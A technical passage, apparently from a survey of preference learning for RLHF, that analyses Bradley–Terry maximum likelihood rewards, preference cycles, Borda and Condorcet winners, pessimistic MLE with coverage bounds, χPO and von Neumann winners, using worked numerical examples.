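Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that does reasonably well against most alternatives. They note the classic objection that the Borda rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

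*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects that the maximum likelihood reward can overrule a majority. In its example, two of five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice and therefore the Condorcet winner. But across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward.

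Adding green changes which option the MLE ranks highest, even though nobody ranks green first. If people compare only red and blue, the MLE gives blue a lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41. With green included and every pair compared equally often, red leads by about 0.31. People's preferences between red and blue stay the same, but red gains more from the comparisons with green because everyone prefers red to green.

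Such reversals can happen even when annotators agree about values. Xing models annotators with limited attention, so the log-odds of a choice are the true reward difference multiplied by how closely the annotator examines that pair. In one of his examples, the multiplier for B against C is ten times that for A against C. A is the best response and the majority is right about every pair, but the MLE ranks B above A because B's advantage over C is much easier to notice than A's. Xing also proves that choice data alone can't separate reward from attention. A close vote may mean that two responses are equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to see.

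Halpern and colleagues also report a worst-case bound, due to Gölz and colleagues, on how much average utility can be lost by always choosing the Borda winner. Each annotator has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter η sets how reliably the option with higher utility wins. The loss is measured by distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the chosen policy. Always choosing the Borda winner can lead to a distortion of about η when η is large, and the distortion never exceeds the order of η². Some loss is unavoidable, because no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

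The Borda proof fails when the two responses are not independent draws. With general weights, dividing the condition for i by its total weight leaves opponents' shares on the right side that depend on i. Each response therefore has its own function f_i, and a higher win rate no longer implies a higher reward. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.9, annotators compare these two pairs equally often, and nobody compares A with C. B has the higher observed win rate, 0.65 against 0.60, but its maximum likelihood reward is 0.41 lower than A's.

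Adjusting for opponents' strength is useful when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because B's easy wins over C are weak evidence of how B compares with A. When the model doesn't hold, the adjustment amounts to a guess about the missing pair. Many real datasets are in this position, because developers combine responses from different models, filter out pairs that seem too easy, or pair the best of N responses with a random loser, and each practice breaks independence.

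### The three-response cycle under different sampling

In the running example, equal weights make all three rewards equal, so the fitted model predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its loss is log 2, or about 0.693, per comparison, while predicting the true preference probabilities would give a loss of 0.637.

If annotators never compare C with A, the MLE fits the other two pairs exactly, with A's reward log 2 (about 0.69) above B's and B's the same amount above C's. The loss is then as low as possible, both on the training pairs and on held-out comparisons drawn in the same way. But under these rewards, the predicted probability that A beats C is 4/5, while the true probability is 1/3. The divergence on this unseen pair is 0.51, about nine times the 0.057 per pair under equal weights.

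Between these extremes, let v be the weight of the C–A pair relative to each of the others. By symmetry the two gaps A−B and B−C have the same size d, which satisfies

σ(d) + v σ(2d) = 2/3 + v/3.

| Weight v of the C–A pair | Gap d | Implied probability that A beats C (truth 0.33) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.74 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.58 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | All tied |
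| 2 | −0.13 | 0.43 | C |

Xing's least-squares approximation gives d ≈ log 2 × (1 − v)/(1 + 2v), which matches every gap in the table to within 0.01. A few C–A comparisons correct only a small part of the error. At v = 0.1, the graph contains the full cycle and unlimited data would show that C beats A, but the MLE still puts A more than one unit of reward above C.

The policy can amplify this gap. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for the three responses and developers fine-tune it with β = 5. At v = 0.1, it then gives A about 92% of the time, and annotators would prefer C to its output in about 64% of comparisons.

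The labels don't favour A here, since the matrix treats all three responses alike. As in the example by Pásztor and colleagues, B or C comes first if a different pair is missing. The gaps are again 0.69, or 0.52 if that pair is included with a tenth of the others' weight. Whoever chooses which pairs to compare can therefore determine the winner without changing any labels.

Perfectly balanced sampling produces a tie, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that the tie is unlikely to survive the randomness of training, so the model would drift towards one option that is no better than the others. Sampling noise alone is enough to break the tie. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the gap between two of the rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and at β = 5 a gap of this size makes one response about twice as likely as another.

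When the model being trained also generates the responses, each response is weighted by how often the model produces it. Suppose it produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The Borda scores are then 0.52 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.53 for C, so C gets the highest reward, largely because it beats A, the most common response. If retraining raises C to 70%, with A at 20% and B at 10%, B scores highest in new comparisons, at 0.58. Repeated rounds of training can therefore keep changing which response gets the highest reward, without ever converging.

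Dong and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a procedure that alternates between fitting a reward and shifting the response distribution towards high rewards. The distribution can stop changing only when the reward is the same for every response the model still produces. In a synthetic experiment with ten rounds, the loss above the unavoidable minimum increased over time.

Some ways of building a dataset hide a cycle completely. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* considers data in which the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources with distributions p₊ and p₋, for example a strong model and a weak one. The odds that i rather than j is the chosen one are

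[p₊(i) p₋(j)] / [p₊(j) p₋(i)],

so a Bradley–Terry reward always fits exactly, with r_i = log[p₊(i)/p₋(i)]. Suppose the strong model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A's reward is then 0.92, B's is 0 and C's is −0.92, whatever people think of the three. A perfect fit to such data shows how the developers generated the pairs, and gives no evidence that human preferences are free of cycles.

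### How much of the loss comes from cycles

In real reward models, a pretrained language model usually turns the response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a reward. Responses with the same embedding get the same reward, so their rewards can't be set separately. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds H, into two parts.

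Let P̃(i≻j) be the average preference probability over all pairs of responses whose embeddings match those of i and j. Then

L(r) − H = E[KL(P(i≻j) ‖ P̃(i≻j))] + E[KL(P̃(i≻j) ‖ σ(r_i − r_j))],

where E is the average over comparisons. They call the first term the embedding loss, because it measures what is lost by treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost. It measures how far the remaining preferences are from anything a single reward can reproduce.

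In their version of the three-response cycle, A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). If the embedding keeps only the first feature, A and C become indistinguishable. B beats A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, which averages to 1/2, so the merged preferences contain no cycle and equal rewards fit them perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the whole excess of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. If the embedding keeps both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is the same.

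The cycle sum gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. Around any loop of three, reward differences add up to zero, so the errors in the three log-odds must add up to the cycle sum C. The mean squared error is smallest when the three errors are equal, which makes it at least C²/9. The divergence for a pair is at least κ/2 times its squared error, where κ is the smallest value of η(1 − η) among the three pairs and η is the smaller of a pair's two preference probabilities. This holds as long as the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the preferences themselves. Combining the two steps gives

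agreement cost ≥ (1/18) E[κ C²],

where the average is over three responses drawn independently.

For the running cycle, C is 3 log 2 and κ is 2/9. If draws may repeat, the lower bound is 0.012, about a third of the true loss from the misfit, which is 0.038. Dong and colleagues also prove an upper bound of one eighth of the mean squared log-odds that remain after the best least-squares fit. Here that is 0.040, much closer to the true loss. Xing tested a similar "one-eighth law" on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two language models, and it predicted the loss from the misfit to within about ten percent.

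Weak cycles barely affect the loss because the excess loss grows with the square of the log-odds. If each response in the cycle beat the next with probability 0.55, the cycle would add only 0.005 per comparison, less than 1% of the total loss. A developer watching the loss would probably not notice the cycle, but if one pair were left out of the data, that omission would still determine which response ranked first.

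Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic data and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). The synthetic annotators came in several types, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and their utilities differed in a way that made their average preferences cyclic. As the embedding's dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on this likelihood without a separate reward model.

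The first two trends support the theory, but the intermediate minimum needs another explanation. In the synthetic experiments, a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, so it allows all the same rewards and the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The observed increase may come from imperfect fitting, since the experiments used gradient descent with a shrinking step size. The DPO results used a fixed policy instead of refitting it at each dimension. Cycles alone therefore give no reason to expect a coarser embedding to achieve a lower loss, although they limit how much a finer one can help.

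### When responses share parameters

The Borda result assumes that every response's reward can change independently. When rewards share parameters, the MLE can fail more badly, ranking one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) showing that this can happen with linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. The theorem holds for a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

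For example, suppose four responses, W, X, Y and Z, have two features each. Most annotators (80%) consider the first feature good and rank the responses W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The other 20% consider it bad and rank them Y, Z, X, W. Both groups slightly value the second feature, so everyone prefers Y to Z. Annotators compare all six pairs equally often.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted linear reward |
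|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | 1.79 |
| X | 1 | −1 | 0.97 |
| Y | 0 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weights are about 0.69 on the first feature and −0.28 on the second. The negative weight places Z above Y, even though every annotator values the second feature. W and X both beat Z with probability 0.8, so matching the data would require giving them the same lead over Z, but W has three times as much of the first feature as X. A negative weight on the second feature lowers W and raises X, which improves the fit. It worsens the prediction for Y against Z only slightly, because these two responses differ by just 0.1.

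This population has no majority cycle, and a linear reward with weights of 1 and 0.1 reproduces the majority order W, X, Y, Z. More data would not lead the MLE to these weights, because they fit the sizes of the majorities less well than other weights do. If each response had its own free reward, the MLE would rank all four correctly, because their win totals of 2.4, 1.8, 1.4 and 0.4 follow the majority order.

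The linear model is a simplification, because developers usually train the embedding along with the final layer. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer classes of rewards. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often trained reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

### Changing the weights or the labels

One response to these failures is to keep the Bradley–Terry loss but weight the comparisons differently. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a reweighting that makes the fitted reward respect both unanimous and majority preferences. In the four-response example, giving the Y–Z pair eight times the weight of each other pair puts Y back above Z. The reweighted loss no longer measures how well the reward predicts a typical comparison, but this is acceptable if the aim is to get the order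 right.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second remedy, which changes the labels. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers replace their votes with the majority choice before fitting. If all pairs are compared equally often, a response's win total is then the number of opponents it beats, so the MLE ranks responses as matrix Copeland does and puts a Condorcet winner first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already take majority votes, usually because they regard disagreement as noise.

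Using majority labels also fixes the problem in the linear example. Some linear reward agrees with all six labels, and multiplying it by a large enough constant brings the total loss as close to zero as one likes. Once the total is below log 2, each comparison's loss is too, so every pair is in the right order. This argument only works when some reward in the class matches every majority, so it doesn't apply to cycles.

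In the three-response cycle, each response beats one opponent, and with equal weights the rewards still tie. If the C–A pair is missing, majority labels make A win every comparison with B, and B every comparison with C, so the likelihood keeps increasing as the A–B and B–C reward gaps grow. With the original votes, these gaps stop at 0.69, but with majority labels they stop growing only if training penalizes large rewards or ends early.

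Xiao and colleagues also argue that unmodified standard training often respects majorities. Many datasets contain at most one label per pair, so each recorded preference is already 0 or 1. A response that beats all the others in such data has won every comparison it was in, and the MLE ranks it first. They offer this to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice despite its theoretical failures.

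This guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's preferences. In the 0.55/0.95 example from the previous section, with one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons in only 30% of datasets. B wins both in 43%, C wins both in 2%, and the other 25% contain a cycle. B is therefore the most likely response to rank first, although A is the population's Condorcet winner. A reward model trained on many similar responses would also pool their labels, so its rewards would probably depend on vote shares again, even with one label per pair.

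Weights can also reduce the influence of near-duplicates. In the earlier example with an exact copy of B, the MLE puts A ahead of B by 0.17 when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives each response a weight equal to the share of the response space closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights, and a penalty keeps the rewards small. If B and its copy split B's original weight, the three-way tie returns.

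Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this correction, adding a near-copy changes the other rewards only slightly if preferences vary smoothly across the response space. But someone has to choose how the correction measures distance between responses, and two answers that differ by one word may have opposite meanings.

The simplest reweighting divides each pair's weight by how often annotators compared it. In the cycle with v = 0.1, counting every C–A comparison ten times makes the three rewards equal again. This also makes the result noisier, because each of the few C–A labels now has ten times the influence of any other label. If annotators never compared C with A, reweighting can't correct the ranking, because there are no C–A labels to count.

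## Pessimistic maximum likelihood and coverage of the optimal policy

The maximum likelihood reward can be wrong because the model is wrong and, when the dataset is finite, also by chance, mostly for responses that annotators seldom compared. A policy that maximises this reward will favour responses whose rewards were overestimated. Zhu and colleagues connect this problem to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as developers optimise a policy against a learned reward. Gao and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022.

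Their remedy, pessimistic MLE, judges each policy by its worst-case value over all the rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the MLE. It needs data about the best policy but not about every policy. The guarantee and the later results that build on it assume that a true Bradley–Terry reward exists, an assumption that the last part of this section drops.

### How close the fitted reward is to the true one

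Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ*·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists d features of response a to prompt s and θ* contains the true weights. In a language model, the features would be the output of the network without its last layer. Feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors at most B.

From here on, n is the number of comparisons. Let x_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and let

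M = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, with ‖u‖_M = √(uᵀMu).

If the fitted weights are off by u, then ‖u‖_M is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ f, where f = C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)].

C is a universal constant, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences the model allows. Their lemma has LB where the proof uses 2LB. If the comparisons leave some combination of weights undetermined, one adds a small number λ to the diagonal of M and a term λB² under the square root.

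The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in the labels. Because the logistic function has slope at least γ, a weight error u adds at least γ‖u‖_M² to the loss beyond its linear part. The MLE's loss is no higher than that of the true weights, so the linear part, given by the gradient at the true weights, must lower the loss by at least this much. That gradient is an average of n label errors, each the difference between a label (0 or 1) and its true probability. The errors are independent with mean zero, so their average shrinks like √(d/n), and dividing by γ gives the bound.

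The factor γ can make the bound very loose. If rewards may differ by up to 5, then 1/γ is about 150, compared with 4 when all rewards are equal. The bound then requires about 1,400 times as many comparisons to guarantee the same accuracy. When one response wins almost every time, the labels contain little information about how much better it is.

A similar bound holds when developers split rankings of K responses into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting each ranking as a whole gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples, provided the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses.

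### Maximising the worst case

The bound concerns the average error over compared pairs, which can be small even if the reward of a rarely compared response is badly wrong. Pessimistic MLE accounts for this in three steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the confidence set of all weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ f.
3. For each policy, find the lowest value it has over the set, relative to a reference, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

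Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, and v the feature vector of the reference. The worst-case value has a closed form:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √[(φ_π − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ_π − v)].

The first term is the policy's estimated lead over the reference. The second is a penalty, equal to f times a coverage term that is large when the data contain little information about this lead.

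The reference is necessary because comparisons only determine differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1) in every comparison, so no amount of data can determine the first weight. The penalty on both responses would be unbounded without a reference, but using the second response as the reference makes the first response's coverage term 1.

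With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost compared with the optimal policy π* is at most

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · √[(φ_π* − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ_π* − v)].

Only the optimal policy's coverage term appears here, which is what single-policy coverage means for linear rewards. Pessimistic MLE chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, so that value is at least as high as π*'s worst-case value. It is also no higher than the chosen policy's true value, because the confidence set contains the true weights. The loss is therefore at most the gap between π*'s true value and its worst-case value. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data don't cover the optimal policy, pessimistic MLE still competes with the best policy they do cover.

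If every response has its own free reward parameter, M is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. The squared coverage term is then the electrical resistance between the target and reference responses in a network where each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is that pair's share of the data. When these two responses are A and C and all comparisons are between them, the resistance is 1. If half the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C, the resistance is 2 + 2 = 4, so the coverage term is 2. With all three pairs in equal shares, current flows along two routes, so the resistance is 2 and the coverage term is √2. If no path connects the two responses, the coverage term is infinite.

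When L and B are fixed, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues prove this with problems in which annotators often compare a2 with a3 but rarely a1 with a3, and a1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than a2. Too few comparisons involve a1 to tell which. If Λ is the largest coverage term allowed and n is large enough, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem of this kind.

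### Four responses and one decisive comparison

Zhu and colleagues also construct an example in which the ordinary MLE fails at every sample size. The example has one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Coverage term relative to a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a2 | about √n |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a1, one with a3 | √n |
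| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with a2 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None | √(n/(n − 1)), about 1 |

The best response, a4, never appears in the data. Its reward relative to a3 is still easy to estimate, because the two differ only in the second feature. Responses a1 and a2 also differ only in that feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them determine its weight accurately. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends entirely on the single comparison of a2 with a3.

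Although a3 is better by one unit, a2 wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. If a2 wins, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the fitted weight grows until the length limit, B = 2 in this example, stops it at about 1.4. A positive first weight puts a1 above a4 and a2 above a3, so the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, chooses a1 or a2. Its true reward is then at least 1.0 below that of the optimal policy.

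The expected loss is thus at least about 0.27 × 1.0, and more data doesn't reduce it because every comparison is between a1 and a2. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but the argument about the first weight applies to smaller datasets too. The length limit prevents a positive first weight only in rare small samples where a1 wins nearly all its comparisons, and these samples lower the 0.27 by less than 0.01.

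Suppose pessimistic MLE uses a3 as the reference. For a1 and a2, the coverage term grows like √n while f shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty does not shrink to zero. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case values of a1 and a2 are at most −0.9 and −1.0, while a3's is zero, so the policy never chooses a1 or a2. It chooses a3 until the penalty on a4 falls below a4's estimated lead of about 0.1, then switches to a4. The loss is therefore at most 0.1 with small datasets and zero with large ones, consistent with the general bound, which here shrinks like 1/√n. With an ordinary 95% lower limit on the second weight instead of the theoretical radius f, the switch takes about 1,100 comparisons in a typical dataset.

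This success depends on the reference. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to a2. But relative to a2, the well-covered response is a1, while a3 and a4 both have coverage terms of about √n. One comparison can't rule out that a2 is better than a3, so any 95% confidence set includes weights that put a3 and a4 below a2. The pessimistic policy would then always choose a1 or a2 and lose at least 1.0. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound also grows when the data contain little information about the optimal policy relative to the reference. A developer therefore has to choose a reference that is well connected to a policy they don't yet know.

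### General rewards and whole trajectories

Large reward models aren't linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend the error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by using a confidence set that contains every reward in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. The class must contain the true reward, but it can consist of neural networks. A reward can also apply to a whole trajectory, meaning a full sequence of situations and actions, without being a sum over steps.

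Without feature vectors, the coverage coefficient is the ratio of errors described in the first section. For a candidate reward r, let

e_r(τ, τ′) = [r*(τ) − r*(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)]

be its error on the difference between two trajectories. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max over r of E[e_r(τ, τ′)] / √E_data[e_r(τ, τ′)²],

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from π and τ′ from the reference. In the denominator, both come from the pairs in the data. For linear rewards this coefficient, computed on the actual dataset, is never larger than the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues.

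With high probability, the loss relative to π is at most a constant times

C(π) · κ · √[log(N/δ)/n],

where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the function linking reward differences to preferences, and N measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards log N is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the result recovers nearly the same rate.

If π is the reference, C(π) is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution that generated one of the two trajectories in each pair as the reference, which guarantees with high probability that the learned policy is no worse than this part of the data.

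Covering a trajectory is harder than covering each of its steps. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data to take the right action at each of ten steps, the ratio is 2 at each step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering individual steps isn't enough. In their construction, every method has a loss that doesn't shrink with more data, even when the true reward is a sum over steps, because annotators judge only whole trajectories. A second lower bound shows that the dependence on the whole-trajectory ratio is unavoidable.

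The method also extends to environments with unknown dynamics. The learner then takes the worst case over plausible dynamics as well as rewards, and the data must cover the steps the target policy takes. But finding the best policy against the worst plausible reward is computationally hard in general.

### What later work relaxes

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts pessimistic MLE to a finite set of prompts and responses, with a separate reward parameter for each pair. The loss again shrinks like 1/√n if the data cover the optimal policy. The paper's coverage condition uses the average reward over all prompts and responses as its zero point. Taken literally, this makes the coverage coefficient infinite when some prompts are more common than others, because no comparison links responses to different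 prompts. Using a reference response for each prompt as the zero point avoids the problem.

Ji and colleagues also relax the assumption that annotators respond to the true reward. In their biased model, annotators respond to an increasing function of it, such as its square. With the square, annotators perceive rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 as differing by 0.17, but rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 as differing by only 0.03. The best response stays the same, but low-reward responses become harder to distinguish. They compare this with asking annotators for numerical ratings under the same bias. With two responses and rating noise of variance one, preferences require more than four times as many samples as ratings. They conclude that the theoretical advantage of preferences comes largely from assuming that comparisons contain less bias and noise.

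For language models, the main obstacle is implementing pessimism in a large network. Standard training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and Zhu and colleagues treat this penalty as a rough form of pessimism. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the usual penalty, the KL divergence, is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

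If a response's probability rises from 0.001 under the starting model to 0.5 under the new policy, the ratio is 500 but its logarithm is only 6.2, so the response contributes only about 3 to the KL divergence. Yet its fitted reward may be badly wrong, because the starting model produced it about once in a thousand samples. The paper instead uses the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself under the new policy. The response contributes 0.5 × 500 = 250 to that average.

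The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation. The original method scores a response by log z, and χPO scores it by z + log z, where z is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. This change gives a guarantee under single-policy coverage for general classes of policies, without a separate reward model or an explicit confidence set. The guarantee still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, because single-policy coverage is not enough when no reward function underlies the preferences.

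Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, address the computational problem for trajectories. They replace the confidence set with penalties on how far a candidate reward and a candidate model of the environment depart from the maximum likelihood fits. Their algorithm alternates between finding the candidates least favourable to the current policy and improving the policy against them. It doesn't require known dynamics, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. On eight simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as the leading earlier methods.

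Wang and Zhou describe the requirement as single-policy coverage, but their bound also includes a term for the intermediate policies that the algorithm tries. If the data contain little information about how the environment responds to those policies, this term can be large even when the data cover the target policy well. The strength of the reward penalty also depends on the target policy's coverage coefficient, which a developer usually doesn't know.

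Pessimism isn't always necessary. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, return to linear rewards and estimate the difference between any two responses by adding up observed log-odds along chains of comparisons, with weights chosen to minimise the variance. Their method then picks the response with the highest estimate. The expected loss falls exponentially, like exp(−n/H) with a constant in the exponent, where H is the largest value of

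γ_i / Δ_i²

over the suboptimal responses. Here γ_i measures the variance of the estimated difference between response i and the best one, and Δ_i is the true difference. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster exponential rate, apart from constants.

This requires stronger coverage. Every difference between two responses to the same prompt must be a combination of compared differences, whereas pessimistic MLE needs this only for the difference between the target and the reference. Chen and Tan show that if some difference is not such a combination, there are two rewards that agree on all the data, and no method does well on both.

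The four-response example satisfies their condition but has only one comparison of a2 with a3, so the variance term for a1 is n and H is at least n. Therefore n/H never exceeds 1, so the exponential bound doesn't improve with more data. If a fixed share of the comparisons were between a2 and a3, H would stay constant and the greedy choice would quickly become reliable as n grew.

### Pessimism when no reward fits

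These guarantees assume that the true reward is among the candidates, except in the biased model of Ji and colleagues. Even there, the distorted reward fits the preferences exactly, so every cycle sum is zero. The guarantees therefore don't apply to cyclic preferences. Zhu and colleagues don't consider such preferences, but we can follow their proof to work out what pessimistic MLE does with them.

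Their proof of the error bound uses the true reward only to show that each label's error has mean zero. If no reward fits, we can replace the true weights with the weights that would fit best given unlimited labels on the same pairs. These weights minimise the average KL divergence described in the previous section. The errors on individual pairs may now have nonzero means, but at the minimum these means sum to zero when each is multiplied by its pair's feature difference x_i. The remaining noise has mean zero, so the rest of the proof still holds.

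The confidence set therefore shrinks around the best-fitting reward, and the loss bound holds with this reward in place of the true one. Pessimism protects against having too few comparisons of some pairs, but not against the difference between the best-fitting reward and the actual preferences, which more labels don't reduce.

In the running cycle, suppose half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C. As before, the MLE converges to leads of log 2 for A over B and for B over C. The resistance calculation above gives a coverage term of 2 for A relative to C, so the data "cover" this difference although they contain no comparison of A with C.

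With C as the reference, the worst-case values are 2 log 2 − 2f for A, log 2 − √2·f for B and zero for C. The pessimistic policy chooses C while f is above log 2. Once f falls below log 2, it switches to A and stays there as f shrinks further, although annotators comparing A and C directly would prefer C two times in three.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval shows how misleading the certainty becomes. The table assumes that the labels match their expected shares, so the standard error of A's lead over C is √(18/n).

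| Comparisons | 95% interval for A's lead over C | Implied probability that A beats C | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 to 2.22 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 to 1.65 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.30 to 1.47 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.33 |

After 100 comparisons, even the lower end of the interval is on the wrong side of 1/2. Chen and Tan's method makes the same mistake. It adds the two observed log-odds to get A's lead over C, and its probability of choosing anything other than A falls exponentially with n.

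Adding a few comparisons of C with A doesn't solve the problem. If this pair has a tenth of the weight of each other pair, the best-fitting reward still puts A about 1.03 above C. A's coverage term relative to C improves slightly, from 2 to 1.87, and the confidence set shrinks around this wrong estimate. The dataset now contains direct evidence that C beats A, but every reward in the confidence set is a compromise between that evidence and the comparisons of the other two pairs.

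If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal. No response then has a lead over the reference, and every response except the reference has a penalty. As long as the confidence set contains the equal rewards, pessimistic MLE returns whichever response the developer chose as the reference. χPO with a starting model that produces A, B and C equally often would converge to the same equal probabilities, because the fitted preferences don't favour any response. Because this example is symmetric, those equal probabilities are also the von Neumann winner.

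Even without a true reward, pessimistic MLE can have a meaningful target, the Borda winner. It finds this winner, given enough data and coverage, when the best-fitting reward follows the Borda scores, as it does under the independent sampling described in the previous section. In the 0.55/0.95 example, it therefore chooses B over the Condorcet winner A under uniform sampling.

A developer could widen the confidence set to allow for cycles. Suppose every cycle sum is at most c in absolute value. Then in the data without C–A comparisons, the true log-odds of A against C can differ from the sum along the chain by up to c. Ignoring sampling error, A's worst-case lead over C is 2 log 2 − c, while B's is still log 2 because annotators compared B with C directly. With C as the reference, the pessimistic choice is therefore A if c is below log 2 and B if c is above it.

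In the running cycle, c has to be at least 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so the cautious choice is B, which actually beats C two times in three. But we can't tell from these data how large c should be, because the labels would look the same if there were no cycle.

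## Learning a policy from the preference matrix without a reward

Pessimistic MLE fails on the three-response cycle because every reward in its confidence set ranks the responses on one scale. A learner can instead estimate the preference matrix P, treat it as a two-player game and look for the von Neumann winner, which is the randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. This allows for cycles but requires comparing more pairs of responses.

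### Estimating the matrix and solving the game

For a small set of responses, the learner estimates each entry by the observed share P̂(i≻j) and chooses the policy π that maximises

min over j of Σ_i π(i) P̂(i≻j),

its lowest estimated win rate against any response. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Randomised opponents need no separate check, because a policy's win rate against a mixture is an average of its win rates against single responses.

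For the example cycle, the solution is the uniform policy, as shown in the first section. If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, the response with the highest reward is also the von Neumann winner, so dropping the reward doesn't change the target for a single choice among responses.

If every entry of P̂ is within 0.05 of the truth, the chosen policy's true win rate is at least 45% against any opponent, even if P̂ reverses some narrow majorities. For three responses, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 960 comparisons per pair are enough to reach this accuracy with 95% probability. Matrix Copeland can need far more, because it has to get every narrow majority right.

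For language models, a network has to predict P for pairs that nobody compared. Ye and colleagues fine-tune a language model to predict which of two responses to a prompt is better, and they use the probability of its answer as P̂. They switch the order of the responses at random, because such models can be biased toward one position. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two responses, their preference model scored 94.8%. A Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same data scored 87.8%. The two models scored within two points of each other in the other three categories. The gain is not evidence of cycles, because processing two solutions together may make a mistake in one easier to detect.

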